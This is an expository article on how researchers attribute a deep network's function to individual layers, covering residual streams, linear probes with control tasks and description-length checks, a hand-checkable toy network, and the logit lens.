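# Attributing network function to individual layers in deep neural networks

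## What a layer is and what its contribution can mean

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that computes its output in a sequence of steps called layers. The input may be an image or a passage of text, and the output a class label or a prediction of the next word. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list on. A training procedure automatically adjusts the weights over many examples until the final output is accurate, but it does not produce a description of what the intermediate layers do.

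Layer attribution means identifying which of a network's layers are responsible for which parts of its function. A layer that contributes little is a candidate for deletion, and a layer that carries a particular behaviour is the natural place to monitor or repair it. A network can have many layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model from 2026, has 61 according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, and Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 93 in the text part of Kimi K3, another Chinese model from the same year. Attribution is difficult because "contribution" has several meanings, and a layer can contribute a lot in one sense and little in another.

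### Activations and representations

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activations, and each position in the list is a unit. To study the layer across many inputs, researchers run $m$ inputs through the network and stack the resulting lists as rows. If the layer has $n$ units, this gives an $m \times n$ matrix, which *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) defines as the layer's representation. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the activations form a grid with several features at each point. Lange and colleagues flatten this grid, so $n$ is height times width times the number of features.

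Two layers of a network may have different numbers of units, but each row of their matrices corresponds to the same input in both, and methods for comparing layers rely on this. The correct labels can therefore be treated as a representation too. Lange and colleagues write each label as a list of 0s with a single 1 in the position of the correct class. For $m$ images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the labels form an $m \times 10$ matrix, and one can measure how far any layer's matrix is from it.

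### Residual connections

In the simplest networks the output of each layer replaces its input. Most modern networks add the output to the input instead, through a residual connection. The repeated unit of such a network is a block, and its update is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_{l+1}(h_l),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting state, $h_l$ is the state after block $l$, and $f_{l+1}$ is the calculation inside block $l+1$. Writing out the updates for a network of $L$ blocks gives

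$$h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + \dots + f_L(h_{L-1}).$$

The final state is the starting state plus one addition from each block. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and say that a layer "reads" from it and "writes" to it. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The paper reports hints that some components cancel earlier writes. For example, some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they may subtract the pattern they detect. A layer's function can therefore include removing information from the stream as well as adding it.

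The terms of the long sum give what each layer adds directly to the final state, but not each layer's full effect on it. The term $f_3(h_2)$ depends on $h_2$, which already contains the additions of blocks 1 and 2. Removing block 1 therefore removes its own term from the sum and may also change every later term.

### Transformers and their sublayers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding, which is the starting state $h_0$. Each block then holds two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions. The MLP sublayer, short for multi-layer perceptron and also known as the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set the arrangement out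 in equations, which in the numbering used here are

$$\hat h = h_l + a_{l+1}, \qquad a_{l+1} = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)),$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat h + m_{l+1}, \qquad m_{l+1} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h)).$$

Norm rescales the vector at each token to a standard size before a sublayer uses it. Csordás and colleagues define the whole block's contribution as $a_{l+1} + m_{l+1}$, which equals $h_{l+1} - h_l$. After the last block, the output head normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

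Papers disagree on what counts as a layer. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) treats each attention or MLP sublayer as a layer, while most other papers mean the whole block. The first count is twice the second, because a network with $L$ blocks has $2L$ sublayers that write to the residual stream (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). Below, "layer" means a block unless otherwise stated.

### Models that change the addition rule

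Several of the largest open models of 2026 no longer use the plain sum, which changes what "the layer's addition" means. *Attention Residuals* replaces the running sum with a separate weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs for each sublayer. The weights add up to one and depend on the model's input. A version that needs fewer resources first sums the outputs in groups. Kimi built its K3 model on this design. An early layer's output may enter layer 40 with a large weight and layer 41 with almost none, so its influence on later layers is a list of weights and cannot be read off a single vector in a shared stream.

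DeepSeek took another route. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, widen the stream into several parallel ones, stored as the rows of a matrix $X_l$, and update them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l).$$

Here $F_l$ is the layer, $A_l$ combines the streams into its input, $C_l$ distributes its output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the existing streams. The difference $X_{l+1} - X_l$ now contains the mixing term $(B_l - I)X_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, as well as the layer's output. Under the definition of Csordás and colleagues, this mixing would count as part of the layer's contribution. DeepSeek's method forces each column of $B_l$ to sum to one, up to a small numerical error, so mixing leaves the total over all streams unchanged. The layer still updates that total by adding its output, multiplied by the sum of the entries of $C_l$.

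*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the simplest of the widened designs, which has four branches and no mixing step. Each branch just accumulates past outputs, so the team can split a block's input exactly into the contributions of all earlier blocks. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to widened designs. Most evidence on layer attribution comes from models with the plain sum, and the definitions below assume it too.

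### Four questions about one layer

Someone who asks what a layer does may want to know what information is available after it. The standard procedure is to freeze the network, record the layer's activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the property in a form the probe can extract, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists as an unsolved problem that probes detect correlations rather than causes. A high score after layer 20 also reflects the computation in all of layers 1 to 20 and whatever the probe could already have extracted from the input. Learning about layer 20 itself requires comparing that score with the score after layer 19.

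Others want to know how much the layer changes the representation. Measuring this requires only the states before and after the layer and a rule for comparing them, without a probe or a chosen property. The rule may be as simple as the length of $h_{l+1} - h_l$. Lange and colleagues hypothesize more specifically that each layer's role is to bring the representation closer to the desired output, and they treat the layers as steps along a path. On that view, the direction of a step matters as well as its length, because a layer can change the representation a lot without bringing it closer to the desired output.

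An engineer who plans to delete the layer wants to know instead how removing it changes the output. To measure this, a researcher runs the network without the layer's contribution and records the drop in performance. Unlike probing a layer or measuring its step, which leave the network's computation unchanged, removal puts the network into a state it would not normally reach. The result always depends on the layers that remain. If two layers do the same job, removing either one may not reduce performance, even though removing both would reduce it severely.

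The last question is what share of the network's performance to credit to this layer. Shares should add up to the whole, but the effects of removing layers generally do not. If removing either of two layers wipes out the entire performance, for example, the two losses add up to 200% of it. Different rules for sharing credit divide this joint effect differently. One family of rules averages a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies such a rule, in the tradition of the Shapley value from game theory, to single neurons in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Another family uses gradients, the rates at which the output responds to small changes inside the network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies one such method, Integrated Gradients, to the image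 network ResNet-50 because its contributions sum to the output score under study.

Different measures of a layer's contribution can disagree widely. Suppose that a layer doubles every activation, and that the network's final answer depends only on whether a certain sum of activations is positive or negative. The layer's addition is as long as the entire incoming state, so it counts as a large change by that measure. Yet a linear probe can recover exactly the same information before and after the layer, and skipping the layer changes none of the answers. Conversely, a tiny addition to the one coordinate that decides a close case can reverse the output.

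The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. It sorts the methods for locating functions in language models into families that include magnitude analysis, causal attribution, gradient detection, probing and vocabulary projection (which reads an internal state through the model's own output vocabulary). However, these families are grouped by technique, and authors can use the same technique to answer different questions. Papers of all these kinds describe their results as the "importance" or "contribution" of a layer, so readers need to check the procedure to see what was measured.

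### What to fix before measuring

Once the question is settled, the researcher still has to make other choices to define a layer's contribution. One is the score, the single number that represents the network's performance or output. It can be accuracy, the logit of the correct answer, the training loss, or the shift in the output probabilities. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* tries the top logit, the sum of the several highest logits, and the entropy of the output, a measure of how undecided the network is. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* scores each neuron on both overall accuracy and accuracy for each digit, so a neuron can matter a lot for one digit and little for the rest. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that which layers appear important when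 removed depends on whether the score is the likelihood of given answers or the accuracy of generated ones.

The unit of attribution can be a sublayer, a block or a group of neighbouring blocks. A block's effect may not equal the sum of the effects of its attention and MLP sublayers, because the MLP's input includes the attention sublayer's output. Blocks in the same model can also differ in kind. Raschka reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro use one type of attention and 24 use another, so a ranking of its layers compares layers of different kinds. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that architectural parts are the right units at all. They cite evidence that representations in language models may span several layers, and experiments suggesting that a whole layer is too coarse to isolate a mechanism. Layers are still convenient units because the architecture defines them, even though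 functions may not divide along the same boundaries.

A layer's measured contribution depends on the inputs, because a layer may be idle on one kind of task and essential on another. Csordás and colleagues ran most of their measurements on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, because earlier work had found mathematics the most sensitive to disturbances inside the model. Their results describe how layers contribute to arithmetic word problems, and a different set of texts might give a different profile. In language models, measurements also depend on which token positions are used. A text of $T$ tokens produces $T$ vectors at every layer, and the rows of the representation matrix may hold the vector for the last token of each text, an average over its tokens, or the vector for every token separately. Interventions can also be limited to certain positions.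 In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect only on the tokens after it, which separates the layer's role in the current prediction from its role in preparing later ones.

The last choice is the baseline, which is what replaces the layer when it is treated as absent. In a residual network, the obvious choice is to skip the layer, so that it adds zero and $h_{l+1} = h_l$. But zero may be far from anything the layer normally adds, and later layers may depend on its usual output even when that output carries no information about the particular input. Using the layer's average output over many inputs instead removes the variation and keeps the constant part. One can also use the layer's output on some other input, or reset its weights to their values before training. In a network without residual connections, skipping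 a layer can be impossible because the next layer may take an input of a different size.

Baselines also differ in how much they remove. When Csordás and colleagues skip a layer, they remove one addition to the stream. In a separate test called residual erasure, they replace the whole state at one token position with an average state over many examples and positions. This removes everything the network has accumulated at that token up to that depth, so the resulting damage can't be attributed to a single layer.

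### The example network

A network small enough to check by hand makes it possible to compare the methods on equal terms. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the four combinations are equally likely. The correct label is the product $ab$, which is $+1$ when the inputs agree and $-1$ when they differ. The state has three coordinates and starts as $(a, b, 0)$. Three residual blocks follow:

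- Block 1 multiplies the first two coordinates and adds the product $ab$ to the third.
- Block 2 subtracts $a$ from the first coordinate.
- Block 3 subtracts $b$ from the second coordinate.

The readout adds the three coordinates and takes the sign of the sum as the answer. A sum of zero counts as half correct, since a coin toss would be right half the time.

| $a$ | $b$ | Label | Start | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | Final sum |
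|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | +1 |

The final state is $(0, 0, ab)$ in every case, so the sum equals the label and the whole network scores 100%. Each of the four columns of states forms a $4 \times 3$ matrix, which is a representation in the sense defined above.

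Block 1 does the only multiplication. Blocks 2 and 3 add no new information to the stream and only clear away the inputs, much like the cancelling components that Elhage and colleagues describe. Unlike blocks in most real networks, each block here computes what it adds from coordinates that no earlier block has altered, so removing a block and keeping the others in order doesn't change what the others add.

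For this network, the score is accuracy with the tie rule, the unit is the block, and the inputs are all four cases with equal weight. "Absent" means that a block adds nothing. Replacing a block's addition with its average has the same effect, because that average is zero over the four cases. Every method described below measures this network.

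## Testing what can be decoded at each layer

Researchers measure what information is available after a layer by training a probe on its activations. Several groups independently introduced this method for deep networks in 2016. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), one of the papers that introduced it, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

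### The procedure

The researcher freezes the network and chooses a property to look for. This can be the label the network predicts or anything else with known values, such as a word's part of speech. The researcher then runs labelled inputs through the network and saves the activations at every layer. Next, the researcher trains a separate probe of the same form at each layer, measures its accuracy on held-out inputs, and plots accuracy against depth.

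The most common probe is linear. For a property with $D$ possible values it computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_l + b),$$

where $h_l$ is the layer's list of activations for one input and $p$ is a list of $D$ probabilities. Training changes only $W$ and $b$. With the usual loss this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

The probe also has to be small relative to the data. An early layer of an image network can have millions of activations, and a probe with that many weights may fit even random labels. Alain and Bengio suggest keeping a fixed random subset of the activations, or pooling each feature over the whole image into a single number.

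### Early results from image networks

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network that has 16 residual blocks and sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A probe on the input got 99% of held-out images wrong. The error fell to 88% after block 3, 76% after block 7, 51% after block 13 and 31% after block 16. It rose only after block 8, by one percentage point. The regularity of the decline surprised them, because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

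Part of the fall in error may come from the probes rather than the network. Pooling leaves one number per feature, so the probe received 3 numbers at the input, 256 after block 1 and 2,048 after block 14. But the number of features also doubled at blocks 4 and 8, where the error barely changed, so probe size can't explain the whole curve.

In a second image network, Inception v3, they placed 17 probes after about two weeks of training and gave each one 1,000 randomly chosen activations. This treated the layers unequally, since some had about 4,000 activations and one had 426,320. The probes' error again fell almost without interruption as depth increased.

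Probes can also expose layers that do nothing. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, deliberately using far more layers than the task needed, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half, even though its weights were not zero.

### Why decoding can improve when information cannot

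A rising curve does not mean that the layers add information about the label. Each layer computes its state from the previous state alone, so the new state can't reveal anything about the label $y$ that was missing before. The data-processing inequality expresses this as

$$I(h_{l+1}; y) \le I(h_l; y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the vectors of all tokens together. The vector at a single token can gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions.

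A layer can, however, make information easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. Yet a reader with ordinary means can predict the subject only from the plain text. To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define

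$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

The first quantity is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach with access to $X$. The second is the usable information, which is how much access to $X$ reduces the lowest achievable loss. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information and no layer can increase it. With a restricted family, a layer can increase it, just as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the layer only makes existing information more usable.

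A probe's loss on held-out data estimates $H_{\mathcal V}$ for the probe's family, so every decoding curve depends on the type of probe. Replacing a linear probe with a small neural network may shift the attribution to an earlier layer, because the stronger probe can do some of the later layers' computation itself. For linear regression with a fixed noise level, Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals the target's total variance multiplied by $R^2$, the share of that variance the regression explains. Regression probes also link decoding to representational distance.

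### Turning a curve into an attribution

A decoding curve gives one number per layer, and researchers use several rules to turn it into a statement about which layer is responsible. The simplest rule picks the layer with the highest accuracy. Another picks the first layer whose accuracy comes within a chosen tolerance of the highest. One can also credit each layer with its gain over the previous layer, then report either the largest gain or the average position of all the gains. Applied to Alain and Bengio's error rates for ResNet-50, these rules give quite different answers:

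| Rule | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | Block 16 (69%) |
| First block within 10 points of the highest | Block 14 (59%) |
| Largest gain over the previous block | Block 14 (10 points) |
| Average position of the gains | 9.7 |

The tolerance matters too. With 5 points instead of 10, the second rule picks block 16.

The average comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, who studied BERT, an early transformer language model from Google. They did not want to probe each layer on its own, because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers and a later layer may discard what an earlier one held. They therefore gave the probe for layer $l$ a weighted sum of the states of all layers from 0 to $l$, and trained the weights together with the probe. The differential score of layer $l$ is the improvement that comes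 from including it,

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(l)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(l-1)}),$$

and the expected layer is the average position of these improvements,

$$\bar E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta^{(l)}}.$$

This is roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, counting only the examples that it gets wrong from the word embeddings alone and right once some later layer is added. Information that a layer only carries forward adds nothing to $\Delta^{(l)}$. However, the score can fall when information from a new layer interferes with the probe's predictions, as happened with the last one or two layers of BERT.

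Tenney and colleagues ran eight labelling tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents (phrases), grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Their second measure was the weight $s_l$ that a probe with access to all layers gave to each layer, which they summarised as the average position $\sum_l l\, s_l$. Both measures gave the same general order of tasks but placed them at different depths. For many tasks, the differential scores were highest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow cues that are enough to label most examples correctly. For instance, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. A layer number based on the differential scores therefore mostly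 describes the easy examples.

An average also hides differences between individual inputs. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after the word's semantic role had become clear. This reverses the usual order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) compared the two ways of probing by training a single-layer probe and a cumulative probe at every layer of a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one.

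In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use the strength of the probe's response instead of its accuracy. Their probe direction at a layer is the average activation for inputs with the concept minus the average for inputs without it, scaled to length one. An input's probe score is the dot product of this direction with the input's activations. They define the belief point as the layer where the average score of inputs with the concept rises most in a single step, and require accuracy there to be close to its peak. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, the belief point was layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness. Toxicity was linearly decodable from early layers, so a rule based only on near-peak accuracy could place it much earlier.

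The belief point's score grows with the scale of the activations even when the concept becomes no easier to decode. The rule can also pick a layer where the probe barely beats chance. In Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-1B model, the belief point for truthfulness was layer 1, where the probe's accuracy was 55.2% and chance was 50%.

### Why the best layer misleads in a residual network

Suppose that block 5 of a 30-block residual network writes a property into the stream and no later block erases it. Every state from $h_5$ to $h_{30}$ then contains that addition, and a probe can find it in all of them. Probe accuracy jumps at block 5 and stays nearly flat afterward. The layer with the highest accuracy then depends on small effects, such as the choice of test examples or a later block that shrinks unrelated parts of the stream and makes the property slightly easier to decode. Accuracy might peak at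 block 23, even though block 5 wrote the property.

Palit and colleagues don't use the most accurate layer because high accuracy may only show that the stream has retained what a much earlier layer encoded. The differences between top layers can also be smaller than the measurement noise. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed the two upper layers of ELMo, an older recurrent language model, for parts of speech. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed for the probe (97.48% to 97.31%), but layer 2 was more accurate with another (97.48% to 97.38%).

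### Checking whether the probe did the work

High accuracy may reflect what the probe learned during training rather than how the network arranged the information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by also training the probe on a meaningless control task. For part-of-speech tagging, each word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

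On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Most of its accuracy could have come from memorising words. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

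A control task rules out only shortcuts that would also work on its random labels, so researchers adapt it to each problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was 0.284 in the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) runs control probes at every layer. When the task was to track whether a count is odd or even, their average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real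 probes reached at least 99.97%. The control results showed no pattern across layers, so memorisation could not have produced one in the real results.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Inferring from low selectivity that the probe learned the task entirely by itself is less safe. The probing method proposed in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. A representation that encodes which word is present also contains what the probe needs to recover that word's random tag.

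Voita and Titov take a different approach and measure how much effort the probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the representations. In their online code, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all $n$ labels have arrived. With $K$ possible labels and later batches $B_2, \dots, B_S$, the total length in bits is

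$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(j)},$$

where $q_b(j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on everything sent before batch $B_b$ gives to the correct label of example $j$. The code is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples. A second version, the variational code, charges explicitly for describing the probe's weights, and it gave similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description-length probes.

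Voita and Titov applied the online code to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Of the ten probe designs tested at that layer, eight ranked the two tasks wrongly by accuracy, but all ten ranked them correctly by code length.

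The two checks give different results for layers 1 and 2. The real tags have the shortest code at layer 1, but Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity at layer 2 (31.4) than at layer 1 (26.0). Their linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on real tags at layer 2. Selectivity was higher only because accuracy on random tags fell by 6 points, since word identity is harder to decode at layer 2. Code length is the more direct measure of which layer makes parts of speech easiest to decode.

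A third check repeats the probing on an untrained network to measure how much of the curve comes from the architecture and the input. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random ones. For parts of speech, accuracy rose from 91.3% at layer 0 to 97.8% at layer 1 of the trained model, and to 95.7% at layer 1 of the random one. About two thirds of the gain therefore required no training above the embeddings, since even random weights mix neighbouring words into each token's vector. For constituents, the trained layer raised accuracy from 75.9% to 86.4% and the random one only to 77.6%, so most of that gain depended on training. The random model's second layer added almost nothing to its first on any task.

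### Decodable information may go unused

A property can pass all these checks and still play no part in the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove this with a network small enough to write out. It takes three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$, computes three hidden units, and multiplies them by the output weights 0, 1 and 0:

$$u_1 = i + j, \qquad u_2 = i + j + k, \qquad u_3 = k, \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot u_1 + 1\cdot u_2 + 0\cdot u_3.$$

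A probe on $u_1$ recovers $i+j$ perfectly, and a probe on $u_3$ recovers $k$ perfectly, but the network does not compute its output by adding $k$ to $u_1$. The weight on $u_1$ is zero, so changing $u_1$ does not affect the output. For the input (1, 2, 3), $u_1$ is 3 and the output is 6. Replacing that 3 with 9, the value $u_1$ takes for the input (4, 5, 6), leaves the output at 6. If the network added $k$ to $u_1$, the output would change to 12.

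A failed probe is also inconclusive. Tenney and colleagues caution that their probe may miss a pattern that is present, for example because the pattern is in a form the probe cannot read. Many researchers therefore use probes to decide where to look, then test what they find with interventions. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, followed up their probes by swapping the states of chosen layers between runs of a model.

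Palit and colleagues examined how much the information that can be decoded from real language models differs from the information those models use. They first replaced each MLP sublayer with a transcoder, which approximates the sublayer's output using a small number of active features, so that they could trace which features contributed to a chosen number. Earlier work traced the logit of the next token, but their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, traces the score of a linear probe. For instance, a model given a report that quotes a toxic message may predict the harmless next word "removed", and the method is used to find the features that made the toxicity detectable.

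For each prompt they traced both the probe score and the next-token logit at the belief point. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the logit's graph, or in both. In Gemma-2-2B, with 50 prompts per concept, the probe score and the most likely next token changed as follows:

| Concept (original score) | Probe-only features removed: score change / tokens changed | Logit-only features removed: score change / tokens changed | Shared features removed: score change / tokens changed |
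|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (102.52) | −61.24 / 0% | −0.70 / 100% | −66.02 / 38% |
| Sentiment (28.31) | −40.42 / 0% | +0.39 / 100% | −27.74 / 30% |
| Reasoning (−21.44) | +5.05 / 0% | +0.53 / 92% | +10.20 / 17% |
| Truthfulness (41.87) | −12.03 / 25% | −0.03 / 100% | −38.94 / 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by 60% without changing any next tokens, while removing the logit-only features changed every next token but barely affected the score. The reasoning scores have the opposite sign because the score was negative on the test prompts, and removal raised it towards zero.

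The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Removing its probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and still changed a quarter of the next tokens. The shared features carried most of the signal, since removing them lowered the score by 93% and changed two thirds of the tokens. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts partly relies on the same mechanisms as generating text.

The low rate of changed tokens is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the probe-only group excludes by definition every feature that the method found important for the next token. The test also checks only the most likely next token, so it would miss a feature that matters several words later. The results still show that much of what makes a concept decodable at a layer can be removed without changing the model's next word. They do not show that the model ignores what the probe detects, since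 every concept has a substantial set of shared features. In other cases, probes and interventions identify different layers.

### Probing the example network

The example network has only four possible inputs, so there is nothing to hold out and one can find the best linear classifier by hand. Its accuracy for the label $ab$, and for each of the two inputs, is:

| Property | Start | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 |
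|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label $ab$ | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input $a$ | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Input $b$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Before block 1, a linear classifier that answers +1 only when both inputs are +1 is right in three of the four cases, and no linear classifier gets all four right. Block 1 writes the label into the third coordinate, where a probe can read it from then on.

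The label is therefore credited entirely to block 1. Its gain is 25 percentage points and the other two blocks gain nothing, so the expected layer is exactly 1. The belief point is also block 1, because the average probe score for the label +1 rises from 0 to 1 there and then stays at 1. Only the highest-accuracy rule fails to single out block 1, because all three blocks tie at 100%.

The size of the gain depends on how the researcher fits the probe. A least-squares probe on the starting state learns zero weights, because the label is uncorrelated with $a$ and with $b$ over the four cases. It outputs zero for every case, which counts as 50% under the tie rule, so block 1 gains 50 points instead of 25. Logistic regression, the two-class form of the standard linear probe, also learns zero weights. A probe that can multiply its inputs would score 100% on the starting state, so block 1 would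 show no gain. The mutual information between state and label is one bit at every stage, as the data-processing inequality allows, but the information usable by logistic regression rises from zero bits to one at block 1.

The label curve is flat across blocks 2 and 3, but the other two rows of the table show that these blocks remove the inputs. After block 2, the first coordinate is zero and $a$ is available only as the product of the remaining coordinates, $b$ and $ab$. A linear classifier can recover it in three cases out of four. Block 3 then removes $b$, and the remaining coordinate, $ab$, carries no information about either input individually. A probe for the label can give leftover inputs zero weight, but the network's readout always adds all three coordinates.

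## Reading the model's answer at each layer and each layer's addition to it

A probe learns its own weights, so it can extract an answer from an intermediate state that the network's output head could not yet produce. Two other measurements use the output head and need no labelled property. The first applies the head to every intermediate state, which shows what the network would output if it stopped there. The second uses the head to split the final score into one contribution per block.

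### The logit lens

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the output head, with its normalisation and output matrix $W_U$, to the state after block $l$:

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)).$$

This requires no training, because every state in a residual network has the same number of coordinates. It gives a full set of next-token probabilities at each depth, and at $l = L$ these are the model's actual output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes it as running the model with the additions of all later blocks set to zero.

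Researchers usually reduce these distributions to a curve. They may plot the rank of the model's final output token, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Belrose and colleagues also record the prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top token stops changing.

Such a curve shows the value at each depth, but attribution needs the change each layer makes. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) credits each layer with the integral of the readout's gradient along the straight line from the previous state to the new one. This integral equals the difference between the readout's values at the two endpoints, so the credit for token $y$ is $q_l(y) - q_{l-1}(y)$, and the credits add up exactly to the total change in probability.

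Nguyen tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as it answered a question about the capital of Vietnam. For the word "capital" in the answer, 0.96 of the probability had appeared by layer 12. Layer 14 then removed 0.08, and layer 15 restored it. Nguyen did not measure the layers below 12 separately, so their contributions were credited to layer 12. The differences also leave out whatever a layer contributes through later blocks, so an early layer that prepares a fact for layer 15 to use may get no credit.

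### Why early states can be misread

Training fits the output head only to the last layer's state. Suppose a network holds its finished answer in coordinates 1 to 100 until the last block copies it to coordinates 101 to 200, where the head reads it. The logit lens would not show the answer until after the last block, and would attribute the whole answer to that block.

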